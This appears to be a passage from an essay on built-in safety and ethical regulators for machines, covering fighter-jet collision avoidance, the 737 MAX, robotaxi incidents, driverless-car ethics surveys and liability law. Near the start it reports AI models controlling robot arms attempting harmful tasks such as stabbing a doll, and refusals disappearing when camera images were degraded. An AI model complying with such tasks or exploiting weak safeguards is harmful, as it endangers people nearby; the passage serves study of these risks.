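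Tests on physical robots have given mixed results. In September 2026 the company Robocurve gave three models control of a pair of robot arms and asked them to do five dangerous things, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task all 20 times. But Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra together attempted the other four tasks in 158 of 160 trials, even though nobody had tried to trick them.

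The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test cannot show which of these prompted the refusals. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that Robocurve used a single wording for each instruction. The third model, MolmoAct2, had no way to refuse in words and completed only six trials, more from lack of skill than from caution. Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted and Fable 34 of 80. As robots become more capable, lack of skill will prevent fewer dangerous acts, so the limits will have to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

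The models show signs of improving. ER 2 improved on ER 1.6 in only a few months, and Robocurve's results were better in a second experiment in November. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that five models attempted 81 of 300 dangerous trials, or 27 per cent, when they had clear camera images. These models refused far more often than those in September, although the mix of models was different, so the change cannot all be attributed to better training.

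The refusals mostly disappeared when Robocurve degraded or altered the images. In a home, a dirty lens or a dark room might accidentally have a similar effect. Checking whether an image is sharp enough is much easier than judging whether an action is ethical, so designers could use a simple fixed rule that makes the robot stop or ask for help when it cannot see properly.

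## What happened when built-in regulators were put into service?

The built-in regulators in service today enforce safety limits and traffic rules. None of them makes wider ethical judgements, such as weighing a woman's privacy against her health. They are still the closest thing to a real test of built-in self-regulation, because they control heavy machines near people outside the laboratory, and investigators have worked out in detail why some of them failed.

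In aircraft, the regulator usually overrules a human pilot instead of a computer's policy, but the two cases are similar. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, treat both the pilot and the policy as controllers that are hard to verify and that a separate system has to monitor.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly a perfectly sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter. In autumn 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which works as follows:

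1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to find its place on the map, and reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points.
3. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
4. When that path touches the profile, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it hands control back.

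The third step is the "recoverable state" test from the Simplex architecture. It works better than a fixed minimum altitude because the height an aircraft needs to recover depends on how steeply it is diving. At 400 knots, even with the wings already level, a 5 g pull-up takes roughly 140 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and about 510 metres from a 60-degree dive. A trigger at 300 metres would therefore act earlier than necessary in the shallower dive and too late to prevent a crash in the steeper one.

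In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, more than three miles up. The aircraft dived while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recounts that Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student told Thuloweit about waking up, seeing the ground approach and pulling on the controls, but by then the system had already begun the recovery.

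### Avoiding needless interventions

Before Auto GCAS, engineers had added six warning systems to the F-16, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine this was because a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot and because the systems often sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports the same behaviour among pilots of private aircraft.

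The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked its requirements in an unusual order, which Hobbs and Li give as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The first requirement rules out interventions that create a danger where there was none, and the second concerns those that are merely unnecessary. The six warning systems explain why preventing collisions, the system's purpose, comes last. In one study of pilots' trust in such a system, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

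To find out how long the system could wait before taking over, test pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns's team found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set the system to take over with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, and a computer can still save the aircraft when it is too late for a person to do so unaided.

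The strength of the pull also matters, because an aircraft that can climb sharply can wait longer before pulling up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes a consensus among researchers that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive". This is a problem for private aircraft, whose autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues report that a test system could partly compensate by choosing among several escape paths. It caused few needless interventions in 53 flights, which also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

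Auto GCAS benefits from a gap between when competent pilots turn away and when the system must act to prevent a crash. Few ethical limits have such a gap. For example, a care robot that waits until the last moment to switch off its camera in the bathroom has probably already filmed something private.

### Thirteen pilots

Hobbs and Li, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2023, credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, gives the same total on its page *Auto GCAS*. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

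These rescues are unusually good evidence for a regulator, since each is a separate event in which an aircraft was about to hit the ground. There is some doubt about individual cases, such as the Arizona student, who was awake and pulling up by the end and might just have recovered without the system. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes in the F-16. A list of rescues cannot confirm that figure because it leaves out any crashes that happened anyway.

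Pulling up is a safe fallback when the danger is the ground, but it could take the aircraft into the path of another. A companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions can choose from nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down, and the laboratory then had to stop each system from flying the aircraft into the danger the other was meant to prevent. The extra responses that Ashby's law requires can therefore conflict with one another.

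The US Navy has been slower to adopt the technology. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights of a similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets and plans to install it from early 2026. Sixteen of the flights checked for false warnings and needless recoveries. The Navy acknowledged in budget documents that automatic ground-collision avoidance could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the newer Super Hornets and Growlers are due to get it too.

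### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grew too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

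Indonesia's transport safety committee reconstructed the first crash in its final report of October 2019. Mechanics had fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the plane's next flight, on 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. The following morning, another crew took off with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered it each time. He then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

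On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings soon after take-off. Boeing had already told airlines to cut the power to the tail motor in such a case, and the crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Both crashes began with a sensor failure, but any sensor can fail, and the other one was working. The rule MCAS followed, to lower a dangerously high nose, was reasonable. The more basic fault was that MCAS acted on a single reading without checking it, and kept acting however often the pilots resisted. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, although the manuals did not mention MCAS. The Indonesian committee criticised both the reliance on one sensor and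 the assumption about pilots.

*Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics* recounts that in 2016, before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot warned a colleague about problems with MCAS. A committee of the US House of Representatives later revealed that, after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX within a day, other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

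The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Switching off is a good fallback because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. The original MCAS failed the first requirement in the ranking used for Auto GCAS because it endangered sound aircraft.

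### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, the following happened:

1. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane.
2. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her, and stopped with her underneath.
3. Its software classified the event as a collision with the side of the car. The safe fallback for such a collision was to pull over, out of the traffic.
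4. The car drove about six metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, dragging her along. It stopped for good when it detected that a wheel was not turning properly.

The woman survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software lost track of her. According to the report, an attentive human driver would have known that something serious had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

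So the camera worked, but the software chose the wrong fallback because its model of the situation was wrong. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, and simply stopping is not always safe. San Francisco's fire department had complained that same year about robotaxis stopping in the way of its engines. But pulling over at the wrong time may drag someone under the car's wheels, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a while. A car that has hit something and cannot account for a pedestrian who was in front of it a moment earlier should therefore stay where it is until a person has checked.

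Cruise made a change of this kind in November 2023, when it recalled the software in 950 cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that Cruise had not shown it that part of the video. Cruise disputed the second claim. In 2024 Cruise paid a federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise had the data needed to diagnose the fault within hours, but outside authorities could act only on what others told them.

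### Waymo and the school buses

The rule about stopping for school buses is fairly easy to write down for a machine. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, and wait until the children are clear. Oncoming traffic is exempt on some divided roads.

In September 2025 a driverless car from Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. A bystander filmed it. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway that the car was leaving, and that its lights and stop sign were not visible from there. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October.

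Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had been collecting evidence from cameras on its buses. In November it reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo updated the software in about 3,000 vehicles by 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. The district reported further violations after the update. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

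In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report describes an incident that month in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

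The rule was not at fault in these cases. By Waymo's account, the Atlanta case was a failure of sensing, although a human driver who sees a stopped school bus with children around it can guess what its lights are doing. In the January case, the safe fallback of asking a person failed. Asking helps only if the person can see more than the machine or judges better, and an assistant answering from a video feed while the car waits in traffic may do neither. A car that kept waiting until the bus moved off would not need an answer, though it would be delayed somewhat when the signals really were off.

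The violations came to light because other people's cameras recorded them. A car that does not detect that a rule applies cannot report breaking it, so the built-in regulator's logs may show nothing wrong.

### What crash statistics can show

Waymo's crash record is very good. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's figures to the end of 2025, which cover about 170 million miles, the reduction was roughly 90 per cent for crashes with serious injuries and 80 per cent for crashes with any injury.

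The comparison is less exact than the percentages make it look, because people do not report all their minor crashes, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. The researchers corrected for this, and the difference is too large for such errors to explain. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about two deaths in 170 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would still have roughly a one in eight chance of having none over that distance. Establishing how these cars compare on deaths will take several times as many miles.

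These figures measure the whole vehicle, including its sensors, its learned policy, its cautious routes and its regulator. The regulator's share depends on three other quantities:

crashes = dangerous actions proposed × share the regulator misses + crashes the regulator causes

Suppose one fleet's policy proposes 2 dangerous actions per million miles and its regulator misses half of them. Another fleet's policy proposes 100, and its regulator misses 1 per cent. If neither regulator causes any crashes, both fleets have one crash per million miles. The crash figures alone would not show that the first regulator is barely useful and the second is excellent. The last term in the formula is also easy to overlook. It includes the injuries from dragging in San Francisco and the two 737 MAX crashes.

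Researchers can isolate a regulator's effect by comparing vehicles that differ only in whether they have it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, made this comparison for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars and found that it cut crashes into the vehicle in front by about half. Nobody can make the same comparison for robotaxis, because no company would operate one with its safety functions switched off.

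The alternative is to simulate what would have happened otherwise. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The estimate may well be right, but it came from the company's own model. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

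Crash figures also don't measure compliance with rules that people can usually break without causing a crash. The clearest example is in Austin, where Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses about 20 times without hitting a child, so the violations did not affect the company's injury record. A robotaxi that blocked a fire engine would not show up in crash figures either. To evaluate a regulator for such rules, outsiders would need to know how often each rule applied, how often the machine obeyed it and how often the regulator had to step in, but the federal reporting order for driverless cars requires companies to report only crashes.

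## Who should choose the rules, and who answers when the machine breaks them?

Someone has to choose the rules in a built-in regulator, often by setting numbers. The threshold in the curtain rule determines how distressed an undressed woman must be before a care robot exposes her to the street, and the weights in Arkin's guilt formula make a friendly casualty count for far more than a civilian one. Whoever set these numbers decided what counts as harm and whose interests come first, and the people affected may never learn that anyone made those decisions.

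The SLEEC method puts users on the team that writes the rules. That can work for a care robot in one building, but a driverless car affects everyone on the road, and they cannot all join a team. Researchers have therefore turned to surveys.

### What people want from driverless cars

The best-known surveys are those of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016. They asked people to imagine a car that is about to hit pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving and killing its passenger. They ran six online surveys in the United States between June and November 2015, and paid each of the 1,928 participants 25 cents.

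| Survey | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative in the car, the likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
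| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, people gave the self-sacrificing car 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car for themselves |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for requiring the sacrifice by law was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The likelihood of buying was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it |

The scores for surveys 3, 4 and 6 are medians. Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma, because each person is safest in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else rides in cars that do not. Governments often solve such dilemmas with a law that binds everyone, as some do with childhood vaccination. But the last survey suggests that such a law could put people off driverless cars altogether, and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

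A made-up example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars would prevent 90 per cent of them, the most optimistic figure that Bonnefon and colleagues quote. If everyone used these cars, 1,000 deaths would remain. A law that prevented 1 per cent of those would save 10 lives a year. But if it also led 1 driver in 100 to keep driving by hand, it would cause about 90 extra deaths. The law would cause more deaths than it prevented if it deterred more than about 1 driver in 900 from using a driverless car.

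This argument assumes that people would do what they told the survey. Hardly any of them could have ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the start of a new debate. Robotaxis have also changed the question, because their passengers do not buy the car or choose its software, and they become pedestrians again once they get out.

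### Challenges to the surveys

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik base the main challenge on that last point, arguing in *Autonomous Vehicles* that the original surveys only ever put people in the passenger's seat. In their first experiment, 300 people divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that swerves to save ten pedestrians and a car that stays on course. Those who imagined themselves as the passenger spent about £20,000 on the car that swerves, much as the earlier results would predict. Those told they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians spent about £40,000 on it. A second experiment with another 300 people gave similar results.

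Martin and colleagues interpret this as impartiality, reasoning that people had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but the scenario did not state any odds. It described one passenger and ten pedestrians, so a purely selfish participant might reasonably have chosen the car that swerves because they thought they were more likely to be a pedestrian. Participants also had to spend the whole budget, so the £40,000 doesn't show that they wanted the car. The experiment does show that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy depends heavily on how researchers describe the situation, and real car buyers probably think like passengers.

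Self-interest may also be weaker than the first surveys suggest. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier experiments by Frank and colleagues, in which people who took the passenger's point of view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

Surveys in other countries have given mixed results. Sui asked 460 people in China about four kinds of car in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*. If they were designers, 56 per cent would build a car that sacrifices the few to save the many, and 44 per cent would buy one, a smaller gap than in the American surveys. Over half were reluctant to buy a car that always protects its owner. But 77 per cent would buy a hybrid, which protects its owner against any number of pedestrians and saves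 the larger group when only pedestrians are at risk. Both cars always put the owner first, so many people must have rejected that policy under one description and accepted it under another.

In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 people in South Korea to choose between cars that differed in price, accident risk and other ways. Whether a car protected its driver or pedestrians did not significantly affect their choices. They cared much more about a low accident risk, and about whether the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the driver, was responsible for accidents. The average may hide some disagreement, because men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to favour cars that protect the driver.

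### Men or women, young or old

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose which of two groups a driverless car should spare. Its results, published in 2018, suggested that people wanted cars to favour women over men, the young over the old, and people of high status over people of low status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that participants could not say that these differences should not matter. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar questions. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did.

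The Moral Machine's researchers replied that the wording had made the new option more attractive, because the other options mentioned killing and this one mentioned only treating lives equally. They said it could just as accurately have been worded as an instruction to "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups. They also had answers from 585,531 of their own users, who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter and could leave any slider in the middle. These users still wanted cars to save more lives and younger lives. Their earlier choices had favoured the rich, but most now preferred to treat people of different social status equally.

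Both sides therefore agree that a forced choice can reveal a bias people would not want in a machine. A manufacturer that trained a regulator on the original answers might have built a car that spares executives before homeless people, and could have cited millions of responses in its defence.

Surveys of this kind can show which rules would cause outrage or drive customers away, but they cannot establish that a popular rule is right. They also reveal little about ordinary driving, because their scenarios specify exactly who will die, whereas a real car has only probabilities and an uncertain view of the road. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* (2025) describes an attempt to study more realistic cases, since accidents often begin with low-stakes decisions. For example, someone at the manufacturer has to decide how much room the car leaves a cyclist, and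 that decision affects far more people than the choice between a passenger and ten pedestrians.

Manufacturers say little about these choices. *All things equal*, a study based on interviews with experts on driverless cars, repeats a report that Mercedes-Benz would put the people in its cars first. The report comes from a manager's remark in 2016, and Daimler, the parent company, denied at the time that it had made such a decision.

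### Settling values while the machine runs

Survey researchers and rule-writing teams both try to settle the values before the machine goes into service. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that this cannot work for every value, because people disagree and change their minds. They want machines already in service to negotiate some questions among the people affected.

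They build on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable limits that law and safety impose. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits, where several answers may be defensible. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how often it flies is negotiable. More flights produce better data but also disturb wildlife and intrude on people living nearby. The right balance may change with the seasons or when the drone moves from a nature reserve to a village.

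Designers would specify how the drone finds out what people want, detects conflicts and updates its preferences, rather than set a fixed balance. The drone would also keep records so that outsiders could check how it reached a compromise. Autili and colleagues present this as a research agenda and have not built such a drone.

Designers would still have a great deal to decide. Suppose three parties score three flight schedules from 0 to 10:

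| Flights per day | Conservation agency | Drone operator | Residents | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Two | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Four | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The drone flies four times a day if it picks the schedule with the highest total score, but twice if it picks the one whose lowest score is highest. A majority vote also gives four flights, because the agency and the operator outvote the residents. Everyone's preferences are the same in all three cases, so the designer's choice of procedure largely determines the result.

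Autili and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that choices about who takes part, who represents whom and what information people receive are themselves ethical decisions. They also hope to avoid reducing different values to a single score, as the table does, but leave open what would replace it. Some of those affected, such as nesting birds, cannot take part. The birds have no scores in the table, so someone would have to decide whether the agency speaks for them when it also wants the data.

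Negotiation is most promising where the parties are few, can all speak for themselves and have time to talk. Two residents could negotiate the temperature of a shared room, but there is no time to negotiate when a car has half a second to brake.

### Whether machines should make moral judgements

A machine that weighs people's values against one another comes close to what philosophers call an artificial moral agent. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, define this as a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's input at the time, and does so on matters beyond safety and security. They argue that companies should stop developing such robots for sale until someone gives good reasons for making them. They reject several of the reasons on offer:

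- **Robots will inevitably face moral situations.** They reply that being in such a situation differs from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises the operator and leaves the decision to her.
- **Moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people.** Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody calls them moral. If the aim is to prevent injuries, the subject is safety.
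- **Complex robots are too unpredictable for fixed rules.** Designers can restrict where such robots work. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this was harmless because all it could do was play Go.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply to this paper and other critics. They point out that nobody objects to safe design, so the dispute is only about whether anyone should build what Moor called explicit agents, which represent ethical principles and apply them to new situations. A crude explicit agent is already possible, such as a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller number because its program aims to maximise happiness.

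Formosa and Ryan respond to the objection that people will never agree on ethics by pointing out that people already agree on a good deal, such as the wrongness of killing for fun. There are also widely accepted principles in medicine and war, where researchers have built early examples of ethical machines. This is persuasive, but the agreement doesn't cover the hard cases for a care robot. Everyone accepts that privacy and health both matter, but that doesn't settle whether the robot should use a bathroom camera.

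Formosa and Ryan are less convincing when they compare ethics with Go. They argue that machines learned expert play even though people cannot fully explain it, so machines might learn morality in a similar way. But a Go program learns from wins and losses defined by the rules of the game, while a program that learns ethics has only people's judgements to learn from, and those can change with the wording of a question.

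The two sides are closer than they first appear. Formosa and Ryan want people to ask which kinds of agent suit which settings, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to keep unpredictable machines out of settings where they could do harm. The critics have the better answer for the bathroom camera. They would leave it out or let the woman and her nurse decide about it in advance. Their answer works less well for a car in traffic, where conflicts between people's interests are unavoidable and the car has no time to ask about them. Some rule inside the car will settle those conflicts, whether or not anyone calls it moral reasoning. A simple, publicly debated rule seems preferable there to a judgement the car makes for itself.

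### Losing the habit of moral judgement

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise*, accepts that people need authorities to simplify their moral decisions. But she worries that if machines take over too many of these decisions, people's "moral muscles" might waste away until they could no longer question their own society's practices. In a care home, for instance, nurses who never have to decide when to override a patient's refusal might stop noticing that refusals raise a moral question.

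Delacroix also thinks that people and machines would change their morals in different ways. People have deep habits, and an unsettling encounter with someone unlike themselves can make them see that something is wrong. A machine has no such habits and would revise its views by calculation alone. Over time its morality might become unintelligible to people, which is enough to make her doubt that autonomous moral agents are desirable.

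This second worry applies only to machines that revise their own values. A regulator with fixed rules has the opposite fault, because it keeps enforcing a rule after people have come to see it as wrong. The worry about moral muscles applies to both kinds, but it is a prediction that Delacroix supports with philosophical argument, not measurements of people who use such systems.

Her remedy is to design systems that advise people and regularly prompt them to think. A care robot might occasionally ask the nurse to decide a difficult case and give a reason. These requests would have to be rare, or staff would stop reading them.

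Iphofen and Kritikos (2019) argue that regulation will fail unless policymakers take account of the ethics of robotics, either to ensure "ethics by design" or to prevent robots from becoming autonomous moral agents. They are right that a policy that ignores ethics leaves it to manufacturers, but a government can pursue both aims. For example, a law that requires the bathroom camera to stay off builds an ethical limit into the robot without requiring the robot to make moral judgements.

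### The British principles of robotics

If people make the rules, it seems natural to hold people responsible for the results. Two British research councils took this view in September 2010, when they brought together a group of experts that included Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The group rewrote Asimov's laws as five principles for those who design, build and use robots:

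1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects. Their makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
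5. It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

Asimov's laws forbid a robot to injure a human being. The British principles, which have no legal force, place duties on people and companies instead of the robot, so a company that sells a dangerous robot violates them. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution likewise treated Asimov's laws as directed at people, although it also asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots.

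This rules out blaming a built-in regulator when it fails, but it isn't an argument against having one. Under the fifth principle, the injured person should be able to turn to a named human or company, and the group suggested registering robots the way countries register cars.

### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this approach breaks down for learning systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

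1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in service can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
3. So for some of the harm it does, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. The robot can't fill it, because robots can't feel remorse or suffer punishment. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be unethical.

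Product liability law rejects the first step, at least for compensation. Since 1985, European Union law has required an injured person to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A new directive extends this rule to software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

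If the hospital robot that learned to save time by driving through a ward injures a patient, its maker may say that nobody could have known it would choose that route. This is a weak defence under the directive, because a robot that runs into patients is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the software is too complex for the patient to prove a defect, the court can presume one when it is likely. Someone therefore has to compensate the patient, even if nobody foresaw the route.

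The maker's only defence is that the state of scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may abolish this defence, and it would probably fail here, since researchers have known for years that machines learn harmful shortcuts. Something closer to Matthias's gap might open if a robot caused harm in a way entirely new to science.

Matthias could reply that liability law compensates victims without showing that anyone deserves blame. But the maker foresaw more than he allows. It knew that the robot would learn routes, even if it did not know which ones, and it chose to reward speed and to release the robot without a shield. People can fairly blame it for those decisions, much as they blame someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground without knowing which child it will bite. If the maker took every reasonable precaution and still could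 not have foreseen the harm, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but that is also true of many accidents with ordinary machines.

The robotaxi cases support this view. Investigators could trace the dragging in San Francisco to decisions about software. The school-bus violation is less straightforward because it followed a remote assistant's mistake, but Waymo had chosen to rely on one person with a video feed for a decision that could endanger children's lives.

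A more serious gap is that the new directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, an invasion of privacy or discrimination alone does not make a maker liable under the directive. If the care robot breaks the woman's arm, she has a strong claim. If it films her in the bath, or always serves her last because she is quiet, she has to rely on other laws, under which she may have to prove more. Product liability therefore covers the harms that ordinary safety devices already address better than the harms that only an ethical regulator would address.

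Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when users help to choose the rules. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a car buyer who knowingly picks one of several moral settings shares the blame for what the car then does. In the case of the negotiating drone, an agency, an operator, a village and the designer of the voting procedure might all share responsibility. To satisfy the fifth British principle, such a machine would need a record of who set each value and when, as well as the name of its owner.

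## How does a built-in regulator compare with regulation from outside?

A rule for robots can bind the people who make and use them, or designers can build it into the robots. Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, draw this distinction and add a third case, in which robots regulate people. A speed limit can work in all three ways. The police can fine a company whose driverless cars exceed it, or the company can program the limit into the cars. A car that keeps to the limit also regulates its passengers, who cannot make it go faster.

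Leenes and Lucivero argue that because robots act by themselves, designers and legislators must consider how to make the robots' behaviour comply with the law. They propose doing this through design. They have social norms in mind as well as laws. For example, a hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family.

*Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) points out that a robot has no legal capacity, so a government can only influence the people who design, build or work with it. The paper uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four ways to do this: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", which means technology that makes some behaviour difficult or impossible. A built-in regulator is a form of architecture, and a government can use it together with law.

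### Speed and unforeseen cases

A built-in regulator acts much faster than a court, though not always fast enough. The robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built checked its options only about once a second, which is too slow for emergency braking. New laws take years to pass and phase in. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in 2021, and its last rules will apply in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But most of this delay comes before a law takes effect, and drivers can obey a speed limit as soon as it exists.

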